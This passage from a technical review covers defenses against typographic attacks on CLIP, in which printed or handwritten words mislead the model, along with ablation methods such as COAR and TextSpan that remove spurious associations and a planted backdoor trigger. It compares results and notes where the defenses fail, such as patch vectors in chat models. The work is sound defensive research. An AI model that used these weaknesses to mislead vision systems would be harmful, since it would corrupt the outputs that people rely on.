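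The loss of 6.35 points on clean pictures is large compared with PAINT's, though the models and test conditions differ. But the change is easy to undo because the original embeddings still exist, so a user can apply $W$ for recognizing objects and leave it out for reading. The researchers also trained a matrix for the opposite purpose, "learn to spell", and found that 64 dimensions were enough for the best score at matching pictures of nonsense strings to their text.

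### One learned word before the class name

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, changed even less. They left both encoders unchanged and trained only a vector, [DP], that acts as an extra word in the text prompt but corresponds to no real word. For example, "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog".

This can work even though the picture's embedding still contains the written word. In the three-feature example, a prefix that changed the embedding of the text "desk" from $(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$ to $(0,\,1,\,0)$ would reduce the similarity between "desk" and the labeled mug from 0.64 to 0, leaving "mug" with the highest similarity, 0.6.

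To find the vector, Azuma and Matsui minimized

$$L=-\log p_{\text{DP}}(y\mid \bar x)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{DP}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\bar x$ is a picture with a wrong label printed on it, $x$ is the same picture without the label, $y$ is the true class, and $p_{\text{DP}}$ gives the probabilities with the prefix in place. The first term trains the prefix so that CLIP predicts the true class despite the printed label. The other term, with a weight of $\lambda=3$, penalizes changes to predictions on clean pictures. Without this term, average accuracy on clean pictures fell from 60.91% to 55.43%. A prefix of two learned words did worse than a prefix of one.

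They trained the prefix on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on ten datasets, with and without printed labels, and on three sets of real photographs. They also tested the projection and PAINT with the same model, ViT-B/32. These figures are comparable because they come from the same setup.

| Method | Clean pictures | Printed labels | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
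| "Forget to spell" projection | 49.50% | 37.44% | 63.61% |
| PAINT | 59.63% | 49.93% | 55.00% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |

Defense-Prefix had the smallest side effects and the best average on real photographs. That average weights the three sets equally, though they contain 171, 110 and 1,000 photographs. Across all 1,281 photographs, the prefix got 773 right and the projection 770, which is effectively a tie. On clean pictures, the projection lost about 12 points and the prefix lost less than one.

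PAINT did best on printed labels and worst of the three defenses on real notes. Azuma and Matsui concluded that their prefix is more robust to changes in how the text looks. A plausible reason is that training the entire image encoder lets it adapt to the fonts and colors in the training pictures, while the prefix, a single vector, can adapt to them much less.

The comparison may still understate PAINT. On the 110 photographs that Ilharco and colleagues had collected, PAINT gained only 8 points (nine photographs) in this comparison, against 41 points in the original test. Azuma and Matsui trained on pictures from ImageNet instead of SUN397, fixed $\alpha$ at 0.35 and used the smaller model. Ilharco and colleagues had found that smaller models benefit less. Each figure may be right for its own setup, but neither shows how well the method works in general.

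A prefix vector trained only to preserve clean predictions, with no printed labels in training, still raised accuracy on real photographs from 46.82% to 51.16%. About a quarter of the full method's gain therefore doesn't depend on learning from attacks, and Azuma and Matsui do not explain why.

Because the prefix doesn't depend on the image encoder's weights, it also works in other programs built on CLIP. In RegionCLIP, which finds objects in a picture and names them, the prefix raised AP50, a score from 0 to 100, from 25.0 to 41.0 on a version of the COCO dataset with printed labels. The score on clean pictures stayed at about 65.5. In this test RegionCLIP received the correct boxes around the objects. When it had to find the boxes itself, the score rose only from 11.0 to 14.4.

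A prefix protects only comparisons between a picture and text. A program that searches for similar pictures by comparing image embeddings would be as easy to mislead as before.

### Preferring the object to the word

Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, went back to training the image encoder, but with a different objective borrowed from language models. Developers often train language models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not. For a picture of a dog with "cat" written on it, the preferred label is "dog" and the other is "cat".

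The quantity that matters is how much the lead of the true label over the written one has grown since training began:

$$h=\frac1\tau\,\big(f_\theta(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x)\big)\cdot\big(t_{\text{true}}-t_{\text{written}}\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ and $f_{\text{old}}(x)$ are the picture's embeddings in the new and the original model. One version, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is a setting. Training pushes the picture's embedding toward "dog" and away from "cat" with a force proportional to $\sigma(-\beta h)$. With $\beta=1$, this factor is 0.5 at the start and less than 0.05 once the lead has grown by 3.

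In preference training, the push to change the model weakens as the model moves away from the original, regardless of how far the preferred answer leads the rejected one. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push does not depend on the original model. On clean pictures, models trained on preferences stayed closer to the original CLIP's predictions than a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way did. Afzali and colleagues also added a penalty for changed predictions on clean pictures.

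They tried two methods related to DPO. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) trains $h$ toward a fixed value and penalizes overshooting it. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single labels marked as desired or undesired instead of pairs.

KTO had the best average accuracy on pictures with printed labels. Over eight datasets, it raised that accuracy from 31.31% to 51.74%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 58.66% to 57.09%. PAINT reached 46.31% with printed labels and 56.74% on clean pictures, and Defense-Prefix reached 40.58% and 57.87%. Nearly half of KTO's advantage over PAINT comes from the satellite pictures of EuroSAT. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, KTO raised accuracy with printed labels from 33.23% to 50.35%, while clean accuracy fell from 54.21% to 53.17%.

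Afzali and colleagues copied the earlier methods' scores from Azuma and Matsui rather than running those methods again, so the comparison is loose. On real photographs, they report averages of 65.40% for DPO, 67.54% for IPO and 66.27% for KTO, against 64.52% for Defense-Prefix. Their scores on two of the three sets are fractions of 96 and 168 photographs, but the full sets have 110 and 171, so they seem to have left some out. A lead of one to three points is too small to be reliable if the test photographs differ, and Defense-Prefix scored higher than DPO, IPO and KTO on the smallest set.

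Their most useful addition may be a control that works after training. In this version, a single matrix $W$ follows the encoders, as in the projection method, and preference training changes only that matrix. One can split it into directions and the factor by which it stretches each one, $W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and then raise the factors to a power:

$$W_t=U\,\Sigma^{t}\,V^{\top}$$

With $t=0$, every factor is 1 and the model behaves like the original CLIP. With $t=1$, it behaves like the further-trained model. Larger values make the model favor objects more strongly, and negative values make it favor the written word. If the further training shrank a direction that carries spelling to 0.9 of its original length, then $t=4$ shrinks it to about 0.66 of that length, and $t=-4$ stretches it to about 1.52 times that length.

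Afzali and colleagues varied $t$ from −4 to 4 and found that accuracy at naming objects fell as accuracy at reading rose. The same model could therefore sort photographs of products with one value of $t$ and read their labels with another. Someone has to know which task each picture is for, because the chosen value applies to every picture.

### Differences between the tests

These defenses are trained on printed text because it is easy to produce, and their ranking depended on whether the test words were printed or handwritten. The test photographs also differ in their objects, words and label lists, so two results may differ because of the photographs rather than the methods.

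Westerhoff and colleagues designed their collection to separate these causes. Nine people wrote the words by hand and photographed the scenes with different phones. The collection also includes a version of each scene with the same word added by computer. Because everything else in the scene is the same, a defense that succeeds on the computer-made version and fails on the handwritten one has learned something about fonts.

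Later methods act on CLIP's internal parts. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) trains a separate network at each layer of ViT-B/32 to represent the layer's activity with a few active features out of many. This makes it possible to adjust the features linked to writing without changing CLIP's weights. *Dyslexify* (2025) needs no training and switches off some of the attention heads that pass on information about written words. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, also act on attention heads while the model runs. They report better results than earlier trained defenses on five CLIP models, with at most 1% of clean accuracy lost.

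## Switching off parts of a network to remove an unwanted association

The simplest way to edit a network is to switch off (ablate) some of its parts, because the editor doesn't have to work out new weights. *GAN Dissection* removed people and curtains from generated rooms by switching off units whose activity matched those objects. A classifier doesn't generate images, so an editor needs another way to find which of its thousands of parts carry an unwanted association, such as a link between water and waterbirds.

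### Estimating what each part contributes

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) estimate how much each part of a network contributes to a single prediction in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. In a convolutional network, the parts are filters, each of which produces one feature map. Switching off a filter means setting its weights to zero. The ResNet-50 in their experiments has 22,720 filters. In a vision transformer, the parts are rows of the weight matrices.

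They summarize each prediction by its margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive when the classifier is right.

Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), switches off a random 5% of the filters, records the margin for every image of interest, and repeats this with another random 5%. For ResNet-50, it does so 100,000 times. It then fits a linear formula for each image $z$ by least squares:

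$$\text{margin}(z)\approx b+\sum_{i\ \text{left on}} w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ estimates how much filter $i$ adds to the margin on that image. A filter with a negative weight pushes the classifier toward a wrong label, so switching it off should help.

Switching off one filter at a time and noting the change takes less compute, but it misses filters that can substitute for each other. If two filters both respond to water and either one is enough, removing one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. COAR removes random sets of filters, which sometimes include both, so it gives each of them some weight. With 5% of the filters missing, COAR's predicted margins had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true ones, against 0.34 for the one-at-a-time method. The correlation isn't higher partly because COAR's formula adds up fixed effects, while real filters interact.

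To make an edit, the user supplies target images, on which the classifier should improve, and reference images, on which it should stay the same. For each filter, the procedure compares the average weight on the two sets with a t-test:

$$\tau_i=\frac{\mu_i^{T}-\mu_i^{R}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_i^{T})^2/n_T+(\sigma_i^{R})^2/n_R}}$$

Here $\mu_i^T$ and $\mu_i^R$ are the filter's average weights on the target and reference images, the $\sigma$ terms measure how much the weights vary within each set, and $n_T$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of target and reference images. The procedure switches off the $k$ filters with the lowest scores. To make a classifier worse at something, it switches off the $k$ with the highest scores.

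Choosing filters by this score alone can harm the reference images. Suppose one filter has an average weight of −0.3 on the targets and 0 on the reference images, while another has 0 on the targets and +0.3 on the reference images. Both get the same score if their weights vary equally, but switching off the first helps the targets, while switching off the second only harms the reference images. The user therefore has to choose $k$ by checking accuracy on other images, and stop before the damage grows.

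### Five edits with COAR

Shah and colleagues first corrected single mistakes by the ImageNet ResNet-50. Switching off three filters changed its label for a ballpoint pen from "keyboard" to the correct one. They made a separate edit for each misclassified image in the validation set, and the median edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.2%, or about 100 of the 50,000 images. In the pen example, the other images most affected by the edit also showed pen-like objects. Rank-one edits also have side effects on similar images.

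The other four edits changed how a network handled a whole group of images. For two of them, Shah and colleagues used Waterbirds and CelebA, which are standard tests of spurious association. Waterbirds shows waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, and classifiers tend to mislabel birds on a mismatched background. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities. The usual measure for both is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it performs worst.

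| Edit | Parts switched off | Accuracy on the target images | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% → 20% | Overall accuracy kept |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 210 of 22,720 | 64% → 83% | Average accuracy kept |
| CelebA, worst group | 26 of 22,720 | 47% → 85% | Test accuracy down 5% |
| Ignore a planted trigger | 25 of 2,306 | 37% → 84% | Change of at most 1% |
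| Ignore words added to objects (CLIP) | 300 (0.4%) | 51% → 89% | Clean accuracy kept |

The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are the most useful for correcting spurious associations. Each edit used 20 training pictures from each group, and the results were comparable to those of specialized training methods, but someone had to know which groups to compare. The CelebA edit raised average accuracy across the groups from 84% to 90% but lowered ordinary test accuracy, so it removed some errors but moved others from a small group to larger ones.

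Shah and colleagues planted a trigger by adding a blue square to half of the "airplane" pictures in CIFAR-10 before training. Ten pairs of images with and without the square were enough to find the filters that responded to it.

In the last test, editing CLIP with 15 pairs of pictures with and without computer-made text raised its accuracy on real photographs with text from 54% to 86%. This is good evidence that the edit carried over from computer-made text to real writing. The photographs, from Materzyńska and colleagues, show only 20 objects, so the test is weaker evidence about new objects and words.

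The edit takes little compute, but the 100,000 test runs before it take a lot. Shah and colleagues got similar estimates with two to five times fewer runs. They expect that ablation is not the best way to edit a model, because it can only turn a part off, and suggest combining their estimates with fine-tuning.

### Describing CLIP's attention heads in words

COAR identifies which parts to remove but doesn't explain what they do. In CLIP, the text encoder can provide that explanation. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits the image embedding into pieces and matches each with sentences.

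The split is possible because each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total. CLIP projects the final total for the class token into the shared embedding space. Leaving aside a normalization step, the image embedding is therefore a sum:

$$x=x_0+\sum_{l}m_l+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c_{l,h}$$

Here $x_0$ comes from the starting value of the class token, $m_l$ from the feedforward network in layer $l$, and $c_{l,h}$ from attention head $h$ in that layer. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, and each collects information from a different mix of image patches.

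Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over many images. This form of ablation is less disruptive than setting a part to zero, which can give the rest of the network inputs unlike those it was trained on. Replacing every feedforward term lowered the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-L/14 only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which together have 64 heads in this model.

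Their algorithm, TextSpan, describes what each of these heads contributes. It starts with 3,498 general image descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT, and embeds them with CLIP's text encoder. For each head, it picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images. It removes that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, then picks the next description.

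Some heads specialized. One head's top descriptions were places, such as "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea". Another head responded to shapes, another to the number of objects, and another to letters of the alphabet. Other heads had no clear theme. Accuracy was still 72.77% when the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that 60 descriptions could express and replaced everything else with averages.

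### Removing the background heads

To reduce CLIP's reliance on backgrounds, Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, marked the heads related to locations by hand, and replaced those heads' contributions with averages, without any training. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds for two sizes of CLIP.

| Picture | ViT-L/14 before | ViT-L/14 after | ViT-H/14 before | ViT-H/14 after |
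|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% | 69.8% | 62.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% | 71.0% | 87.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

In ViT-L/14, the edit raised worst-group accuracy by 25.2 points and hardly changed accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds. In the smaller ViT-B/16, it raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 57.5%. The largest model, ViT-H/14, gained the least and still mislabeled more than half of the waterbirds on land. It also mislabeled over a third of the waterbirds on water, so many of its errors on waterbirds must have a cause other than the background.

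The researchers also removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result. This raised ViT-L/14 to 57.7%, about two fifths of the gain from removing the background heads, and ViT-B/16 to 52.3%, more than half of the gain. With only two labels, almost any disturbance can shift the balance between them, and the best of five trials also benefits from luck. Removing the background heads did better in all three models, but the raw gain overstates the benefit of choosing the right heads.

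This kind of edit is also only partial, because replacing a head's contribution to the embedding with its average does not remove what the head has passed to later layers. Gandelsman and colleagues did not study these indirect effects.

### Background knowledge and background bias

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) object in *Debiasing CLIP* that many of the heads TextSpan picks out recognize backgrounds in general. Removing these heads stops the model from confusing a background with a bird, but also removes knowledge of backgrounds that a user might need for sorting photographs by scene. Reading the heads' descriptions by hand is also slow and often inconclusive.

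The Locate-Then-Correct method looks for attention heads that tie the background to the bird. It uses only pictures in which the bird and background don't match, such as a landbird on water, and divides them into those that CLIP labels correctly and those it gets wrong. For each picture, it finds the head that contributes most to the choice between the two labels. A head found more often among the errors probably carries the misleading association, while one found more often among the correct answers probably recognizes the bird itself.

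The method replaces the output of the first kind of head with its average and strengthens the second kind. To do that, Yeo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and turned each difference into a direction $u$ in CLIP's embedding space. They then changed the output $c$ of each bird head to

$$c+\frac{c\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

which doubles the part of the output that lies along $u$.

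To test their objection, they asked CLIP to name the background instead of the bird. Removing the heads that recognize backgrounds lowered accuracy much more than removing the heads their method selected. Removing the selected heads also had little effect when CLIP had to identify both the bird and the background. So, at least on Waterbirds, the association and the knowledge of the background are partly in different heads.

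The next table gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy on Waterbirds. Its figures for the original models differ from those of Gandelsman and colleagues, so its rows are comparable only with each other.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 49.7 / 72.1 | 44.5 / 72.3 | 50.3 / 69.5 |
| Removing heads chosen with TextSpan | 62.3 / 76.7 | 61.8 / 78.5 | 58.7 / 71.5 |
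| Locate-Then-Correct | 73.3 / 74.6 | 74.6 / 84.1 | 71.3 / 74.9 |

Ablation accounts for only part of the improvement. When Yeo and colleagues tested the two steps separately, strengthening the bird heads helped more than removing the misleading ones. Their method also had more information, from validation pictures labeled for both bird and background. When CLIP itself predicted the background labels, worst-group accuracy fell to 61.8% in ViT-B/16 but stayed about as high in the two larger models.

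A harder test was CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 ImageNet animal classes, split into those with easy backgrounds and those with hard ones. On the hard photographs, removing the TextSpan heads lowered accuracy in all three models, by 1.3 to 3.6 points. Locate-Then-Correct, reusing the misleading heads it had found on Waterbirds, raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points, so most of its large gain on Waterbirds did not carry over.

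The separation also failed for gender, because the heads that linked gender to occupation were the same ones that recognized gender. CLIP labels some occupations far more accurately for one gender than the other, and in the ten most affected occupations the average gap in ViT-B/16 was 74 points. Locate-Then-Correct reduced the gap to 10 points, while using the TextSpan heads reduced it to 42. But the Locate-Then-Correct edit probably also weakens the model's ability to recognize gender when a task requires it.

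### Finding the heads that read

Writing is a more distinct cue than a background because it occupies known patches of the image. *Dyslexify* uses this to find the attention heads that let written words mislead CLIP. It first trained linear classifiers on the class token at every layer to name a word printed on a picture. The classifiers did poorly in the early layers, but their accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end. The increases came from the attention layers, while the feedforward networks tended to lower accuracy.

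The method then scores each head by how much of its attention goes to text. For a picture $x$, let $A_{h,t}(x)$ be the attention that the class token pays to patch $t$ through head $h$. The score is

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{h,t}(x)}$$

The researchers printed words across the two lowest rows of patches in 10,000 photographs and measured the share of each head's attention that fell on those rows. If an image has 14 rows, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 2/14, or about 0.14, per picture. Most heads showed no preference for the text region, but a few in the second half of the network scored far above the rest.

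A high score shows that a head looks at text, not that it causes errors. The next step therefore tests the heads one at a time, in order of their scores, on ImageNet-100 (a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes) and on a copy with misleading words printed on the pictures:

1. Switch off the next head, along with those already chosen, and measure accuracy on both sets.
2. If accuracy on the pictures with words doesn't improve, leave the head on and go to the next one. Stop after ten such heads in a row.
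3. If accuracy on the clean pictures is now a full percentage point or more below that of the original model, leave the head on and stop.
4. Otherwise, add the head to the set and continue.

The edit removes only what these heads write to the class token, so they still update the patch vectors. The final set contained 8 of 144 heads in the smallest of five models and 29 of 288 in ViT-L, which had the largest share of the five.

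A further experiment confirmed that written words mislead CLIP through the selected heads. In each head, the class token's attention weights add up to 1, including the weight it gives itself. The researchers set that weight to a chosen value $\alpha$ and rescaled the weights on the patches to add up to $1-\alpha$. As $\alpha$ rose, the heads took in less from the image and the written words misled CLIP less often. Lowering $\alpha$ made the attacks more effective.

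### How well Dyslexify works

On ImageNet-100 pictures with printed words, accuracy rose by 16.74 to 22.06 points, depending on the model. On clean ImageNet-100 pictures, no model lost more than 0.66 points. But the one-point tolerance applies only to ImageNet-100. ViT-L lost 1.74 points on a set of aircraft photographs and 1.17 on food.

On ViT-L, *Dyslexify* compares the method with Defense-Prefix, the learned word that Azuma and Matsui add to the text prompt. The first three rows are for real photographs of objects with misleading notes.

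| Test set | Original CLIP | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (1,000 photographs) | 54.40% | 62.20% | 71.00% |
| Materzyńska's set (180) | 50.56% | 82.78% | 60.56% |
| Ilharco's set (110) | 61.81% | 71.82% | 76.36% |
| Clean ImageNet-100 | 79.76% | 81.70% | 79.52% |
| Clean food | 90.48% | 89.83% | 89.31% |
| Clean aircraft | 36.36% | 32.94% | 34.62% |

Dyslexify did better than Defense-Prefix on two of the three sets of photographs with notes and far worse on the third. Its lead on Ilharco's set is only five photographs. Across all 1,290 photographs, Dyslexify labeled about 903 correctly and Defense-Prefix about 850, but these totals mainly reflect RTA-100, which contains most of the photographs.

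Dyslexify's weak result on Materzyńska's photographs held up when Liu and colleagues reran both methods on ViT-L, where Defense-Prefix got 77.2% and Dyslexify got 60.6%. The result depends on the model, though. In the smallest model, Dyslexify raised accuracy on the same photographs by 31 points, to 85%. A greedy search that stops at the first head to exceed the tolerance may miss useful heads further down the list, and larger models have more heads that it could miss.

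The researchers also tested a version of CLIP that other developers had adapted to classify skin lesions. Printing misleading words on the pictures lowered its accuracy on all four test sets. The search for heads used one of the sets, ISIC2019.

| Test set | Clean, before | Clean, after | With words, before | With words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.80% | 77.47% | 55.19% | 70.92% |
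| Melanoma | 84.10% | 84.40% | 62.10% | 81.40% |
| BCN20k | 31.99% | 32.49% | 19.65% | 26.46% |
| HAM10k | 35.66% | 40.20% | 19.48% | 24.42% |

The edit recovered almost nine tenths of the lost accuracy on the melanoma set but less than a third on HAM10k, where the model has to choose among seven diagnoses. Clean accuracy rose slightly on three sets. Accuracy is low for a medical tool even without an attack, so the edited model still has other hazards.

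### Switching off learned features

A head can serve several functions, and removing it removes all of them. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* works with the smaller features that a sparse autoencoder learns for a layer. In ViT-B/32, the autoencoder turned the 768 numbers in each vector into 49,152 possible features. Many of these respond to a single recognizable thing, such as blond hair or water, while the original units tend to mix several.

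To remove an association, the researchers divided training images by whether the misleading cue was present. They then zeroed the features whose average activity was higher with the cue than without it by more than a threshold.

On Waterbirds, where the unwanted association is with backgrounds, this raised worst-group accuracy only from 22.43% to 24.61% in the best layer. On CelebA, where the task was to identify gender without relying on blond hair, it rose from 77.78% to 81.11%. All the worst-group percentages on CelebA are multiples of 1 in 180, so that gain is six portraits. Switching off the model's original units in the same way brought no gain on Waterbirds and at most two portraits on CelebA. When the researchers accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups, the best results rose to 36.6% on Waterbirds and 86.67% on CelebA.

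The researchers suspect that a cue spread over much of the picture, such as a background, becomes entangled with other features as it passes through the network. This fits their finding that the best layer was early for Waterbirds and in the middle for CelebA, but two datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

The method worked better on written words. Switching off 495 features in the last layer, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on Materzyńska's photographs from 54% to 79%, compared with 83% for Defense-Prefix. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Combining the two defenses gave 88%, since switching off features changes how CLIP processes the image and Defense-Prefix changes the text it compares the image with. On RTA-100 and Ilharco's photographs, the combination was no better than the stronger single defense.

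### Finding text-reading heads without labels

COAR, Dyslexify and the autoencoder method all need images that someone has labeled or sorted. The method from Liu and colleagues can use unlabeled images to find the attention heads that respond to text in images. It trains a separate set of sparse features for each head in the last fifth of the network, then looks for what the images that activate each feature have in common.

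The clarity score of a feature is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate it most. A feature that responds to ducks scores high because those images all show ducks. The score is lower for a feature that responds to writing, since its images show things as different as a camera lens, a book cover and a shop front. Liu and colleagues average the score over each head's features and select heads whose average is at least one standard deviation below the mean for their layer.

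They tried a second score, which measures how much each feature depends on patches with printed text. It requires pictures with added words and a small labeled sample to set its threshold. In the selected heads, they direct all of the class token's attention to itself, as in the $\alpha=1$ setting of the Dyslexify experiment.

The table shows average accuracy over five sizes of CLIP.

| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's set | Ilharco's set |
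|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by text dependence | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Clarity, switched off only when active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The new method is clearly better on RTA-100 and on Materzyńska's photographs, and about equal to Dyslexify on Ilharco's. On clean pictures, the largest model did worse than the average, losing 3.3 points when the heads were chosen by the clarity score. For each image, the version in the last row switches off only the selected heads whose output passes a threshold for being unusually large compared with their output on pictures without text. This cut the largest model's loss to 0.4 points.

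Liu and colleagues tested random heads more thoroughly than Gandelsman and colleagues had, with 20 draws per model. On average, removing random heads lowered accuracy on pictures with words in three of the five models, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 4 to 12 points. In the largest model, though, removing the best random draw gave accuracy within 0.2 points of removing the selected heads on pictures with words.

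The heads respond more to the look of writing than to its meaning. Replacing the printed words with scrambled letter shapes barely changed the ranking of heads in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.978). An attacker would therefore gain little by choosing another word, though that would help against the rank-one edit that made CLIP treat "iPod" as blank paper. Handwriting that is badly distorted or very faint might still get through.

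The clarity score is less reliable when the unlabeled pictures contain only a few different words, because the top images for a text feature may all show the same word, and CLIP then treats them as similar. With five words printed across the pictures, the correlation between the score and the heads' measured effect fell from 0.611 to 0.166 in ViT-B/16, and to zero in ViT-H/14. The user therefore has to supply varied images, though the images don't need labels.

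### Losing the ability to read

Switching off the heads that let written words mislead CLIP also makes it worse at reading. *Dyslexify* measures this loss with a test in which CLIP matches pictures of words to a short list of candidates. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 55.53% to 25.03%, and ViT-L's from 65.77% to 35.50%. The three larger models lost 12 to 20 percentage points. The researchers recommend the edited models only for uses in which misleading text is a greater danger than failing to read text.

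Switching heads off only when they are active does not solve this problem. A street sign activates the reading heads just as an attacker's note does, so the method would probably stop the model from reading either. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much reading ability their models lose.

A much simpler defense is to detect text in the picture and blur it before CLIP processes the image, which leaves CLIP unchanged. The Dyslexify paper tested this on ImageNet-100 with printed words, and blurring beat the paper's own method in all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original. Blurring adds a step for every image, while the edit adds no computation once made. Blurring also depends on the detector, and clean printed words are easier to detect than handwriting. Still, when the goal is only protection, and not understanding how CLIP processes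 text, an edit is worth comparing with this baseline first.

### Systems that use the patch vectors

Dyslexify protects only the class token. That is enough for zero-shot classification, which uses nothing else from the image encoder. But many chat models that accept images, such as LLaVA, pass the patch vectors to a language model. Those vectors still contain information about the written word, so swapping in the edited encoder may do little to protect such a system.

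Liu and colleagues tried to extend their method to three chat models of this kind, Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. They trained new sparse features on each model's image encoder and set the selected heads' output to zero for every vector. They tested the models on 3,166 multiple-choice questions at each of three levels of attack.

The gains were only about one percentage point in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. Switching off randomly chosen heads from the same layers worked just as well at the easy and medium levels. Switching off the selected heads was better only at the hardest level, by 28 questions. In InternVL3.5, the number of correct answers stayed within three of the original at every level, even though some of the selected heads were unusually active on the test images.
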